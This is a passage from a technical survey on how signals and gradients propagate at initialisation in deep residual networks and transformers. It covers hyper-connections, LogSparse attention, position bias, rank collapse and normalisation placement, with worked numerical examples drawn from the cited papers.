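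Fully connected ReZero networks of up to 10,000 layers were successfully trained to fit their training set. In a 32-layer comparison, ReZero fitted CIFAR-10 between 7 and 15 times faster than the alternatives, and an ordinary residual network without normalisation was slower than a plain network. The effect on final accuracy was smaller and less consistent. Adding ReZero to standard image classifiers lowered the error from 6.24% to 5.93% at 110 layers but raised it from 6.27% to 6.58% at 56 layers.

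A residual network can have isometry at initialisation without its branches starting at zero. Gadhikar and Burkholz (2022), in *Dynamical Isometry for Residual Networks*, construct random starting weights that give ReLU residual networks exact isometry at finite width and depth while balancing the branch and the skip connection. In most of their experiments, this initialisation did better than both Fixup and starting with α = 0.

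### The limit of infinite depth

A branch factor of 1/L, smaller than De and Smith's 1/√d, allows a bound on the Jacobian without averaging over random weights. If every branch Jacobian has norm at most c/L, every singular value of the whole product lies between (1 − c/L)ᴸ, which is about e⁻ᶜ, and (1 + c/L)ᴸ, which is below eᶜ. For c = 1 and large L, these limits are about 0.37 and 2.7. With 1/√L in place of 1/L, the upper limit rises to roughly e^(c√L), or e^(10c) for 100 blocks. Stability then depends on the branches' random signs cancelling, and training can align them.

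*Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (Chaintron, Chizat and Maass, 2026) analyses training with the 1/L factor. Each block has two layers with M hidden units, and the skip connection carries D numbers. As depth, M and D grow, the steps from block to block approach an ordinary differential equation (ODE) in which depth acts as time.

At initialisation, the branches make L random contributions of size 1/L, which add up to only about 1/√L, so the stack approaches the identity as L grows. Learned changes are correlated, so L changes of size 1/L add up to a total of order 1. The network can therefore start with a Jacobian close to the identity and still learn features in every block.

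Chaintron and colleagues prove that training follows gradient descent on the ODE model, with an error made up of 1/L, √(D/(LM)) and a term that depends on the data. For 100 blocks and D = M, the first two terms are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring unknown constants. The result goes beyond initialisation, but it covers only a fixed number of training steps and smooth nonlinearities, and it does not show that the loss becomes small.

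### Learned mixing between residual streams

Recent language models test what happens when training can alter the identity path. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replace the single residual stream with n parallel ones, usually four. If the rows of X are the streams, each layer computes

Xₗ₊₁ = HₗXₗ + pₗF(rₗXₗ)

The row vector rₗ combines the streams into one input for the layer, the column vector pₗ distributes the output among them, and the n×n matrix Hₗ mixes the streams. All three are learned and can depend on the input.

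Every Hₗ starts as the identity, so the network is equivalent to an ordinary residual network at initialisation. Zhu and colleagues saw no spikes in the training loss of their models with 1 billion parameters. Their model with 7 billion parameters reached a given loss 1.8 times faster than its ordinary counterpart.

But the direct path is now the product of all the Hₗ, and nothing keeps that product near the identity once training begins. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found that it drifted far from the identity in a model with 27 billion parameters and 60 such layers. The product's gain, defined as its largest absolute row sum for signals and its largest absolute column sum for gradients, peaked at about 3,000. Spread evenly over 60 layers, that is a factor of only 1.14 per layer.

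Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) address this by making every Hₗ doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix never increases the length of a vector, and it preserves the average over the streams. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold at any depth.

Differences between streams can still vanish. Suppose there are two streams, and each matrix keeps 0.9 of each stream and adds 0.1 of the other. The average passes through unchanged, but the difference is multiplied by 0.8 at each layer, so after 60 layers it is about 10⁻⁶ of its original size. The constraint prevents explosion along the direct path and keeps the signal from vanishing in one direction, which is a much weaker property than dynamical isometry.

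| Result for the 27-billion-parameter model | When | Unconstrained mixing | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain of the combined mixing | with learned weights, at an unstated step | about 3,000 | about 1.6 |
| Gradient norm | throughout training | unstable, with a surge in the loss near step 12,000 | stable, similar to ordinary residual connections |
| Score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks | after training | 48.9 | 51.0 |

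None of these results comes from initialisation. The standard starting weights for unconstrained mixing give a gain of exactly 1, so a check before training would have shown no problem. Despite the instability, the unconstrained model still did better on BBH than the ordinary residual model, which scored 43.8.

The gain of mHC exceeds 1 because its constraint is only approximate. The method makes all entries positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, found that 20 rounds are often too few. In a trained 24-layer network, column sums of the combined matrix differed from 1 by up to 220%. Their version builds each Hₗ as a weighted average of the 24 possible reorderings of four streams, so it is always doubly stochastic. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also reports that the norm of mHC's combined matrix grows with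 depth, but stays near 1 under exact constraints.

Yang and Gao also compared the designs at three model sizes. The table gives the final loss on new text.

| Design | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 3.536 | 3.321 | 3.240 |
| Unconstrained mixing | 3.473 | 3.273 | 3.244 |
| mHC | 3.473 | 3.243 | 3.204 |
| mHC-lite | 3.477 | 3.249 | 3.185 |

Unconstrained mixing had a clear advantage in the small model but none in the large one, where its gradient norms during training were much larger than those of the constrained versions. Of the three models, exact constraints helped only the large one.

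The constraint applies only to Hₗ, so the branches can still amplify signals. In mHC, the weights that write a layer's output back to the streams range from 0 to 2. The language model *Motif 3* (2026) was trained with this upper limit gradually lowered to 1, because values above 1 can repeatedly amplify the outputs of earlier layers.

The mixing may not be necessary. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 15 billion parameters, changing one component at a time. The ordinary residual model had a loss of 1.678. With several streams and learned reading and writing, the loss fell to 1.657 with unconstrained mixing, 1.659 with mHC's constraint and 1.660 with every Hₗ fixed at the identity. The constraint removed the risk of mixing but also most of its small benefit. Zhang and colleagues chose the fixed identity for their own design, and Tencent's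 Hy4 preview model also uses it.

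## Attention: short paths between distant positions and their weight before training

Attention connects any two positions in a single layer, which is one of the reasons Vaswani and colleagues gave for building the transformer on it. They compared designs by the longest path a signal may have to take between two positions in a sequence of length n. The last column of the table gives the number of steps or layers for one example.

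| Design | Longest path | From position 1 to position 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | order n | 1,023 |
| Convolution with windows of k neighbouring positions | order n/k | 1,023 with windows of three |
| Attention restricted to r neighbouring positions | order n/r | 32 with r = 65 |
| Dilated convolution | order log n | 10 with windows of three and doubling dilations |
| Full attention | constant | 1 |

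Vaswani and colleagues wrote that shorter paths between distant positions make long-range dependencies easier to learn. Results with skip connections in recurrent networks support this. But path length, like the recurrent skip coefficient, does not depend on the size of the factors multiplied along the path, so even a path with one factor can be weak if that factor is small.

The 2026 monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* repeats the comparison and concludes that gradients "can flow directly between distant positions without being attenuated through intermediate states". This is literally true, since a one-layer path has no intermediate states, but the gradient along that path is still multiplied by the attention weight αᵢⱼ. If position i spreads its attention evenly over 1,024 positions, as it roughly does before training, each weight is about 0.001.

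Vaswani and colleagues identified a related drawback, which they called reduced effective resolution. Suppose one of the 1,024 values matters and the others are unrelated vectors of the same length. In the average, the relevant value shrinks to 1/1,024 of its length, while the other 1,023 add up to a random vector about 32 times as long as that. To counter this, they ran several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Heads can learn to attend to different values, but at initialisation they all compute nearly the same average.

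### The LogSparse theorem

Full attention compares every pair of positions, so its memory use grows with the square of the sequence length. Li, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Locality and Breaking the Memory Bottleneck of Transformer*, wanted to forecast long time series, such as electricity use recorded every 15 minutes. In their LogSparse design, each position, or cell, attends only to itself and to cells whose distance is a power of two. The list for cell l is

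l, l − 1, l − 2, l − 4, …, l − 2^⌊log₂ l⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Their theorem has two parts:

- For every cell l and every j ≤ l, a stack of ⌊log₂ l⌋ + 1 layers contains at least one path from cell j to cell l.
- For j < l, the number of distinct paths increases at a rate of O(⌊log₂(l − j)⌋!).

The proof uses the binary expansion of the distance l − j, which is a sum of different powers of two. For example, 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, so a signal can travel from j to j + 1, then to j + 5, then to j + 13. The length of each hop is a power of two, so each cell on the route attends to the previous one. The number of hops is the number of ones in the binary expansion, which is at most ⌊log₂(l − j)⌋ + 1 and therefore at most ⌊log₂ l⌋ + 1. If layers are left over, the signal can stay at the same position, because every cell also attends to itself. The hops can come in any order, which gives 3! =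 6 routes for a distance of 13.

Eleven layers are enough for cell 1,024. Li and colleagues concluded that information could still flow from any cell to any later one, with far less memory. They also took the rapid growth in the number of paths as a sign of "a rich information flow" for modelling long-term dependencies.

The first conclusion restates the theorem. The second doesn't follow from it, because it treats the number of paths as a measure of how much information they carry. The count is also less regular than the formula suggests. Reordering the hops gives 9! = 362,880 routes for a distance of 511 but only one for a distance of 512. (Other routes exist, such as two hops of 256.)

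### Many paths, one fixed total

The effect on the weights is clearest in full attention without a mask. With 1,024 positions, 11 layers and equal attention weights, there are 2¹⁰⁰ paths from any input position to any output position, each with a weight of 2⁻¹¹⁰. Their weights sum to 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024. A twelfth layer would multiply the number of paths by 1,024 and divide the weight of each by 1,024, so the total would not change.

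This cancellation is a general property of averages. Each attention matrix has rows that sum to 1, and so does the product of any number of them, because an average of averages is still an average. The shares of the l positions that can influence the output at position l therefore add up to 1, and their mean is 1/l, for any depth, pattern of connections and attention weights. Positive weights made the derivative explode in the sum over paths for an ordinary network, but here softmax fixes the total at 1.

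In the LogSparse design, the longest list for l = 1,024 has 12 entries. With equal weights, one path through 11 layers may carry a share as small as 12⁻¹¹, or about 10⁻¹². (Leaving out position 0, which is before the start of the sequence, raises this to 11⁻¹¹, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹².) The mean share per position is 1/1,024, roughly 700 million times as much as 12⁻¹¹. A proof that at least one path exists is therefore almost no evidence of how much influence a position has.

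Extra paths do affect how the total is divided. The table gives the exact split for LogSparse attention with four cells, three layers and equal weights.

| Input cell | Paths to cell 4 | Share of cell 4's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.037 |

Cell 1 gains at the expense of the others. No choice of connections can give all four cells a large share.

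The averaging argument leaves out two parts of a transformer. One is the value matrices. Each layer multiplies the vectors at all positions by the same value matrix (we can treat the output matrix as part of it). Without residual connections, and with the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of output l with respect to input j is therefore j's share times the product of these matrices. That product can vanish or explode with depth, as in a deep linear network, but it does not change the relative shares. An input can also affect an output by changing the attention weights. For an earlier position j, each layer's contribution to this effect is also proportional to αᵢⱼ.

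The other omission is residual connections. They add a path along which averaging does not weaken the signal, but this path only connects each position to itself. A signal still has to pass through attention at least once to reach another position.

Li and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for their design than the number of paths is. On road traffic data recorded every 20 minutes, a variant with additional local connections could process 576 time steps with the memory that full attention needed for 254, and its error score was lower (0.150 against 0.161). When both processed 576 steps, full attention was slightly better, at 0.147. Li and colleagues reported that training on this dataset and on the 15-minute electricity data was very unstable with the Adam optimiser, so they had to switch to a version that raises the learning rate gradually at the start and lowers it later.

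### A lower bound on the gradient

Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks*, derived bounds on gradients rather than on the number of paths. Their network is recurrent, but each step also receives a weighted average of all the states so far:

sₜ = hₜ + Σᵢ αᵢₜhᵢ

hₜ₊₁ = φ(Vsₜ + Uxₜ₊₁ + b)

Their first theorem assumes uniform attention, so every αᵢₜ is 1/t. For a sequence of T steps, the norm of the loss gradient at an early state is then at least of order 1/T. Their second theorem assumes that each step attends equally to at most κ past events and to no others. If a chain of d hops through such events connects the relevant steps, the norm is at least of order 1/κᵈ, however long the sequence is. With κ = 10 and d = 2, the bound is 0.01, up to a constant. Increasing the number of hops lowers the bound much more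 than attending to a few extra events.

Kerg and colleagues' derivation for uniform attention needs several assumptions, although they call the ones on V mild. They assume there is no nonlinearity between one hidden state and the next, so every step has the same Jacobian V. They also assume that V is normal, meaning it commutes with its conjugate transpose, and that all its eigenvalues have magnitude below 1. Finally, they ignore the effect of the states on the attention weights, assuming that each state is close to the average of all of them. The result therefore applies to a simplified network and puts a condition on its weights instead of assuming a random distribution for them.

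The bound is also one-sided. For a single unit with recurrent weight v and T = 1,000, the equations give the derivative of the last s with respect to the first h exactly:

| Recurrent weight v | Without attention | With uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 10⁻³⁰¹ | 2 |
| 0.75 | 10⁻¹²⁵ | 42,000 |

All three weights satisfy the condition on V. Uniform attention prevents the gradient from vanishing exponentially in each case, but at v = 0.75 the gradient grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The theorem gives 1/T only as a lower bound, so it does not establish that the gradient has a workable size.

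Of the two bounds, 1/T fits the start of training. Kerg and colleagues point out that attention weights typically start out uniform, and that gradients early in training may be closest to this case. The bound 1/κᵈ assumes that attention is already on the relevant events and all other weights are zero. Random scores do not identify the relevant events, and softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. A fixed mask like LogSparse makes κ small before training, but it selects cells by distance, not relevance. With κ = 12 and d = 11, 1/κᵈ is 12⁻¹¹, the same as the weight of one LogSparse path.

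Kerg and colleagues measured gradients mostly after training. In the denoising task, a network has to find and reproduce symbols scattered through a long sequence. With 1,000 steps, gradients exploded in a trained plain recurrent network and vanished in a trained LSTM, but stayed stable in the versions with attention. They also report that gradients remained stable throughout training with full attention.

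They then built a sparse version that stores only recent states and those that have received the most attention. On sequences of 2,000 steps, an LSTM with sparse attention reached 99% accuracy on the denoising task, compared with 15% for an ordinary LSTM, while full attention ran out of memory. On shuffled MNIST digits, where the useful information is spread over the whole sequence, the sparse-attention LSTM reached 94.3%. A recurrent network with length-preserving weights and no attention did better, at 96.6%.

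### Which positions get the influence before training

Individual positions can get more or less than the mean share of 1/l. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies models that have no residual connections and use a causal mask, which hides later positions. It proves that the first position's share of every output approaches 1 as layers are added. The theorem holds for both trained and random weights, provided that the query and key weights and the products of value matrices are bounded.

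The mask causes this drift. If we trace an output back through the layers, each layer passes some of the influence to earlier positions and none to later ones. The influence collects at the first position because there is no earlier position to pass it to. Wu and colleagues found that limiting attention to a sliding window slows the drift, but that the influence still ends up at the first position of the whole sequence.

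Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated the shares in a transformer with random weights. The title refers to a known weakness of language models, which use information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. At initialisation, position i gives a weight of about 1/i to itself and to each earlier position. Tracing back one layer from the last position therefore leads to a position chosen evenly from the whole sequence, and the next layer back leads to one chosen evenly from the part up to that point. Each layer multiplies the position by a random fraction between 0 and 1, whose typical value is 1/e. After H layers the typical position is l/eᴴ, so about seven layers are enough to get from position 1,024 to the beginning. For long sequences, the density of influence at the fraction x = j/l is

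(ln 1/x)^(H − 1) / (H − 1)!

To add residual connections, Chowdhury weights the attention average by *a* and the position's own vector by 1 − *a*. The table applies these formulas to 1,024 positions and 11 layers. The mean share in each column is about 0.001.

| Input position | No residual connections (a = 1) | a = 0.5 | a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
| 512 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
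| 1,023 | 9 × 10⁻³³ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,024 | 8 × 10⁻³⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.31 |

With residual connections, the first and last positions both have more influence than the middle, which Chowdhury describes as a U shape. But in this model only the last position benefits from being recent, since position 1,023 has even less influence than position 512.

These shares describe a single output, but a language model's loss usually includes a prediction at every position. This gives early positions a further advantage because they contribute to more outputs. In one layer with equal weights, position 1's shares add up to 7.5 over all 1,024 outputs, while position 1,024's add up to 0.001.

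Chowdhury checked the theory on an untrained 24-layer network with the architecture of the language model Qwen2-0.5B, using sequences of 2,048 tokens. The test measured how strongly each input embedding affected the sum of the final outputs at the last position. These measurements had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the predicted shares. The rank correlation was also 0.99 between measurements from networks with and without rotary position encoding, a common way of marking positions that some researchers had blamed for the weakness in the middle. Untrained GPT-2 networks showed the same pattern.

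This is good evidence for the overall shape at initialisation, but some of the paper's stronger claims need qualification. The paper describes a "dead zone" in the middle, with influence of order 1/(H − 1)!. For 24 layers, that is about 4 × 10⁻²³, but the measured ratio between the highest and lowest influence was only about 100. The factorial applies to signals that pass through attention in every layer, whereas residual connections let a signal pass through attention in one layer and skip it in the others.

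The derivation also assumes that attention scores approach zero as the network gets wider. Vaswani and colleagues' scaling can instead keep the variance of the scores at 1, though smaller initial weights make attention more uniform. If the weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02, as in OLMo 2, and the width is 896, as in Qwen2-0.5B, the scores have a variance of about 0.13, so a typical attention weight is within a factor of about 1.4 of the uniform value.

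Chowdhury also simplifies by replacing the value matrices with a single positive number. In a random network, signals that pass through attention in different sets of layers go through different random matrices, so their squared sizes add up, rather than the sizes themselves. The formula is therefore more reliable for the order of positions, which a rank correlation tests, than for sizes.

After pretraining, the highest influence was about 1,000 times the lowest, so training had not removed the pattern, though it had spread the peak at the last position over the final 10–15% of the sequence. The broad advantage of recent text was therefore learned. Chowdhury argues that positions in the middle also learn more slowly because their gradients are smaller. But a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns near the beginning can also help it in the middle. Chowdhury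 does not claim that the initial bias cannot be overcome or that the measured derivatives directly show how well a model retrieves information.

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) let the weight of attention differ between layers. Under boundedness conditions like those of Wu and colleagues, they prove that at infinite depth, later positions keep some influence if the sum of these weights is finite, while all the influence moves to the first position if the sum is infinite. A constant weight, as in Chowdhury's model, gives an infinite sum, so residual connections delay the drift to the first position but do not prevent it.

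Herasimchyk and colleagues compared predicted and measured influence in ten pretrained models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. They expressed the mismatch as the average distance that influence would have to move for the prediction to match the measurement, as a fraction of the sequence length. The mismatch was 0.62 when the prediction left out residual connections, 0.60 when it gave attention and the residual path equal weights, and 0.09 when it used weights measured separately in each layer. Predicting which positions have influence therefore requires knowing how strongly each layer mixes positions, not just that a residual path is present. Because the measured weights came from trained models, this result does not show how influence is distributed across positions at initialisation.

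The training data also affect which positions a network favours. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to retrieve a label from a list. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly, as the theory predicts. Accuracy was lowest in the middle only when the answers in the training data were more often near either end.

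## Attention: collapsing tokens and vanishing query and key gradients

Before training, attention is nearly uniform, so each layer adds almost the same average to every position. This makes the vectors at different positions, called tokens here, more alike with depth. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, they all point in the same direction. Yet transformers can approximate almost any function of a sequence, including functions that give every position a different output.

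### Universal approximation and rank collapse

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that transformers with trainable position vectors can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded domain, with arbitrarily small average error. Each block needs only two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden units in its feed-forward layer.

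The proof constructs the weights in three stages. Feed-forward layers round every token to a grid with spacing δ. Attention layers then give each token a value that identifies both the token and the whole sequence. Finally, more feed-forward layers convert each value into the desired output.

The attention stage enlarges the differences between tokens. Suppose two tokens are 0.2 and 0.5, and δ is 0.1. One layer selects the smaller token and adds ten times the gap between them, which gives 3.2. A later layer does the same to the other token, which becomes 27.5. If the second token had been 0.6, the results would have been 4.2 and 36.6, so the token 0.2 gets a different value in each context. Yun and colleagues point out that averaging the tokens would not be enough, because different sequences can have the same average.

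The construction selects tokens this precisely by putting essentially all the attention on the highest-scoring ones, which requires very large query and key weights. It also needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) blocks for n tokens of d numbers each. For ten tokens of two numbers each and δ = 0.1, that is roughly 10²¹ blocks.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied attention layers without skip connections or feed-forward layers. They measured how far the tokens are from being identical by subtracting the best common vector from every token and taking the size r of what is left. With one head per layer, they proved that a layer changes r to at most

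k · r³

where k is proportional to a bound on the weights. If k = 1 and r starts at 0.5, the bound is 0.002 after two layers, 7 × 10⁻⁹ after three and 4 × 10⁻²⁵ after four. The exponent triples at every layer, so the collapse is doubly exponential in depth.

Products of fixed averaging matrices usually shrink the differences between tokens by only a constant factor per layer. Attention shrinks them faster because its weights depend on the tokens. Two positions average the sequence differently only to the extent that the tokens differ, so as the tokens become more alike, the averages do too.

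The two theorems are compatible because they cover different networks. Yun and colleagues' blocks have skip connections and feed-forward layers, which Dong and colleagues' blocks lack. The universal approximation proof also uses huge weights, which make k enormous, and the bound k · r³ shows a collapse only if kr² is below 1. Typical random weights are much smaller. In practice the collapse also extends well beyond the range the bound covers. When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from the standard language models BERT, Albert and XLNet, the tokens collapsed rapidly both before and after training.

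Dong and colleagues proved that, with skip connections, infinitely many choices of weights keep r from shrinking, however deep the network is. Their example sets all the value weights to zero, so attention contributes nothing. This is another existence result, so it does not show what happens with random weights.

A simulation in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) passed 32 tokens through six layers with random weights. The rank of the token representations stayed at 32 with skip connections and fell to 1 without them. But rank counts independent directions, however little the tokens differ along them, so 32 nearly parallel tokens can still have rank 32.

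### Why identical tokens stop queries and keys from learning

If all the tokens are identical, so are their value vectors, and every weighted average of them gives the same result. Changing the query or key weights therefore doesn't change the output, so their gradients are exactly zero. The value weights can still receive a gradient, because they change the vector being averaged.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, proved this and calculated what happens when tokens are only similar. Let ρ be the average similarity between two tokens, with 0 for unrelated tokens and 1 for tokens that point in the same direction. With uniform attention and tokens of a fixed typical length, the derivative of the output with respect to the query weights has a typical size proportional to 1 − ρ, while the derivative with respect to the value weights grows with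 ρ. For 512 tokens of 512 numbers each, the query derivative is 1.4 times as large as the value derivative at ρ = 0 and about 1/150 as large at ρ = 0.9, according to these formulas.

Skip connections slow the rise in similarity but do not stop it. With uniform attention, each layer applies a random value matrix to the average token and adds the result to every token. This leaves the differences between tokens unchanged but doubles the mean square of the part they share. For 128 unrelated tokens, Noci and colleagues' formulas give a similarity of 0.50 after 7 layers and 0.99 after 14. They prove that the similarity tends to 1 with depth if each branch keeps a constant strength. Multiplying the branches by 1/√L in a network of L layers, as in De and Smith's residual networks, keeps the similarity in this example near 0.01 at any depth.

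These formulas treat the feed-forward layers as linear. Noci and colleagues also tracked token similarity in transformers trained to translate German into English. Deeper models started with more similar tokens and had more trouble separating them. In principle the first layers can recover, since their tokens still differ and their query gradients are not zero.

The mismatch between query and value gradients may also help explain why transformers usually train better with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, than with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In the same translation task, an ordinary transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers scored 31.4 with SGD and 35.4 with Adam on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Noci and colleagues removed the normalisation layers and scaled the branches by 1/√L, which raised the SGD score to 32.8. Multiplying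 the attention scores by a constant, which enlarges the query and key gradients, raised it to 35.7.

### A critical scale for query and key weights

Noci and colleagues assume uniform attention, so their theory cannot describe what happens when the query and key weights are large. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, remove this assumption by letting the number of tokens T and the width d go to infinity. They describe the tokens by q, the average squared length divided by d, and p, the average dot product of two different tokens divided by d. The similarity ρ is therefore p/q.

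The query and key weights are initialised with variance β√(log T)/d, where β sets their scale. For unrelated tokens with q = 1, the attention scores are therefore normally distributed with standard deviation β√(log T). The factor √(log T) is needed because softmax exponentiates each score, and the largest of T random scores grows with T.

The average of these exponentials comes mainly from scores near β² log T, while the largest of T scores is about √2 · β log T. If β is below √2, the sequence contains many scores near β² log T, so many tokens share the attention. If β is above √2, it contains none, and the few largest scores take a fixed share of the total. Giorlandino and Goldt derive this transition from the random energy model, which physicists use to study disordered materials.

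When tokens overlap, their scores for a given query have a part in common. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores, so only the remaining variation counts, and it is proportional to q(q − p). This gives the critical value

β_c = √(2/(q(q − p)))

Let Y be the sum of the squared attention weights at one position. It is 1/T if the attention is uniform, 1/2 if two tokens share it equally and 1 if one token gets all of it. In the limit of infinitely many tokens, Y is 0 below β_c and 1 − β_c/β above it. If the value weights have variance σᵥ²/d and the skip connection multiplies its input by α, an attention layer changes q and p to

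q′ = σᵥ²(p + (q − p)Y) + α²q

p′ = σᵥ²p + α²p

For q = 1 and p = 0.5, β_c is 2. The table uses σᵥ² = 1.

| Scale β | Skip connection | Y | New q | New p | New similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | none | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Below 2 | α = 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | none | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 4 | α = 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.57 |

Below β_c, a single layer without a skip connection makes all tokens identical. Adding a skip connection or raising β to 4 lowers the similarity to 0.67. But at β = 4, each position attends to only a few tokens, and the random weights determine which ones. This is called entropy collapse because such concentrated attention has low entropy. Skip connections cannot prevent it because they do not change the attention weights.

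Ordinary initialisation is well below the transition. β is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √(log T), so scores with variance 1, the target of Vaswani and colleagues' scaling, give β = 0.38 for 1,024 unrelated tokens. A longer sequence lowers β unless the weights grow. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) identified a related effect, rank collapse "in width", which comes from a longer context instead of more layers.

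In real sequences the transition is gradual. Giorlandino and Goldt expect their formulas for the uniform phase to be accurate up to about β_c/2, where fluctuations in the sum of exponentials stop being Gaussian. In simulations with 1,024 tokens, the similarity after one attention layer followed the predicted pattern except near the transition.

### Training on either side of the transition

Giorlandino and Goldt first trained a one-layer transformer to fill in missing words in TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. With small β, attention started out spread over many tokens and became more varied as the model learned. With large β, the entropy of attention soon fell close to zero and the model did not train effectively. Reducing the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0001 partly fixed this, so concentrated attention makes training harder but not always impossible.

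They then used the theory to predict which initialisations of a 60-layer BERT model would train. The predicted region has β below √2 and α above a minimum that rises with depth. The limit of √2 comes from the first layer, where tokens are nearly unrelated. In later layers the tokens are more alike, so β_c is higher.

The experiments tested a few points in this diagram. With the standard query and key weights (β about 0.02), 60-layer models trained successfully at α = 1.5 and α = 2 but failed at α = 1, the usual strength of a skip connection. Models with β = 1.8 failed at all three values of α. These models had only 12 layers, to rule out rank collapse as the cause.

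The full update rules, including the feed-forward layers, can be applied to unrelated tokens with the settings of these runs. After 60 layers, they give a similarity of about 0.9996 for α = 1, 0.93 for α = 1.5 and 0.7 for α = 2. Tokens can therefore become quite similar without preventing training. The results agree with the prediction, but six settings on one dataset are too few to locate the boundary exactly. Schoenholz and colleagues, by contrast, trained networks across a range of depths and weight variances.

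### Training without query gradients at the start

In Giorlandino and Goldt's formula, the query gradient vanishes if all tokens are identical. For β below β_c, it vanishes even when the tokens differ, because every term depends on sums of squared or cubed attention weights, which go to zero as the sequence gets longer. The same is true of the key gradient.

With uniform attention over T unrelated tokens, changing one score affects the output by only about 1/T. The effects of T independent changes add up to about 1/√T, or 0.03 for 1,024 tokens. The gradient is therefore small but not zero in a finite sequence. Measurements with 2,048 to 8,192 tokens confirmed that, below about β_c/2, it tends towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

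Giorlandino and Goldt call this a paradox. The query and key gradients vanish below β_c, and attention gets stuck on a few tokens above it, so it seems that attention should not be able to learn from either starting point. Yet models that start with β far below β_c do train.

They explain that the calculation assumes all pairs of tokens are equally similar, which holds only at initialisation. From the first step, the token embeddings receive a gradient through the skip connections, whatever the value of β. Once the embeddings change, some tokens become more alike than others, and the result no longer applies. Suppose an early update moves 100 of 1,024 tokens in the same direction. A change in the query weights can then raise the scores of all 100 together, which affects about 10% of the attention instead of 0.1%.

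The explanation is plausible, and attention did become more varied during training in the one-layer runs. But Giorlandino and Goldt did not test the explanation directly, for example by freezing the embeddings. The runs do show that a transformer can train even if its query and key gradients nearly vanish at initialisation, provided other weights have gradients that can change the tokens.

Changing attention itself also reduces rank collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt subtract the average value vector from the output of attention, which removes σᵥ²p from both update formulas. Below β_c, attention then contributes almost nothing at the start, and the skip connection preserves the similarity between tokens. With this change, a 30-layer BERT-style model trained in a setting where the ordinary version failed. Nait Saada and colleagues similarly propose removing the outlying eigenvalue of the attention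 matrix, which is roughly the same as subtracting the average when attention is nearly uniform.

### Normalisation before or after the skip connection

The original transformer uses post-norm, which normalises the tokens after adding each branch. Most recent models use pre-norm, which normalises only the input to the branch:

post-norm: x ← N(x + F(x))

pre-norm: x ← x + F(N(x))

In a post-norm network, every token vector has the same length at the start of each layer, so the attention average makes up a similar share of each layer's result. In a pre-norm network, the token vectors grow longer with depth, so each new average makes up a smaller share. The table applies Giorlandino and Goldt's formulas to attention layers with small β, α = 1, σᵥ² = 1 and a starting similarity of 0.01, ignoring feed-forward layers.

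| Attention layers | Similarity with post-norm | Similarity with pre-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.98 |

With post-norm, 1 − ρ eventually halves at every layer, whereas with pre-norm it falls only in proportion to 1/L. Noci and colleagues also found that pre-norm slows the rise in similarity, and that where the normalisation is placed matters little once the branches are scaled by 1/√L.

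Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, tracked token collapse during training. Their models had 48 layers, a causal mask and about 180 million parameters, and predicted the next token of web text. They calculated that attention's near-uniform averaging at initialisation raises token similarity at every layer, while the feed-forward layers lower it slightly. To test the cause, they subtracted the uniform average from the attention matrix, and most of the rise disappeared.

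During training, post-norm can also prevent the gradient from repairing a collapse. Their models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root-mean-square size in the forward pass and divides the gradient by the same number in the backward pass. Post-norm applies this division to the skip connection as well as the branch, so the whole gradient can shrink if the vectors grow before normalisation. A 48-layer model has 96 such steps, and a factor of 0.8 at each would leave about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the gradient. Pre-norm divides only the gradient that passes through the branch, leaving the skip connection unaffected.

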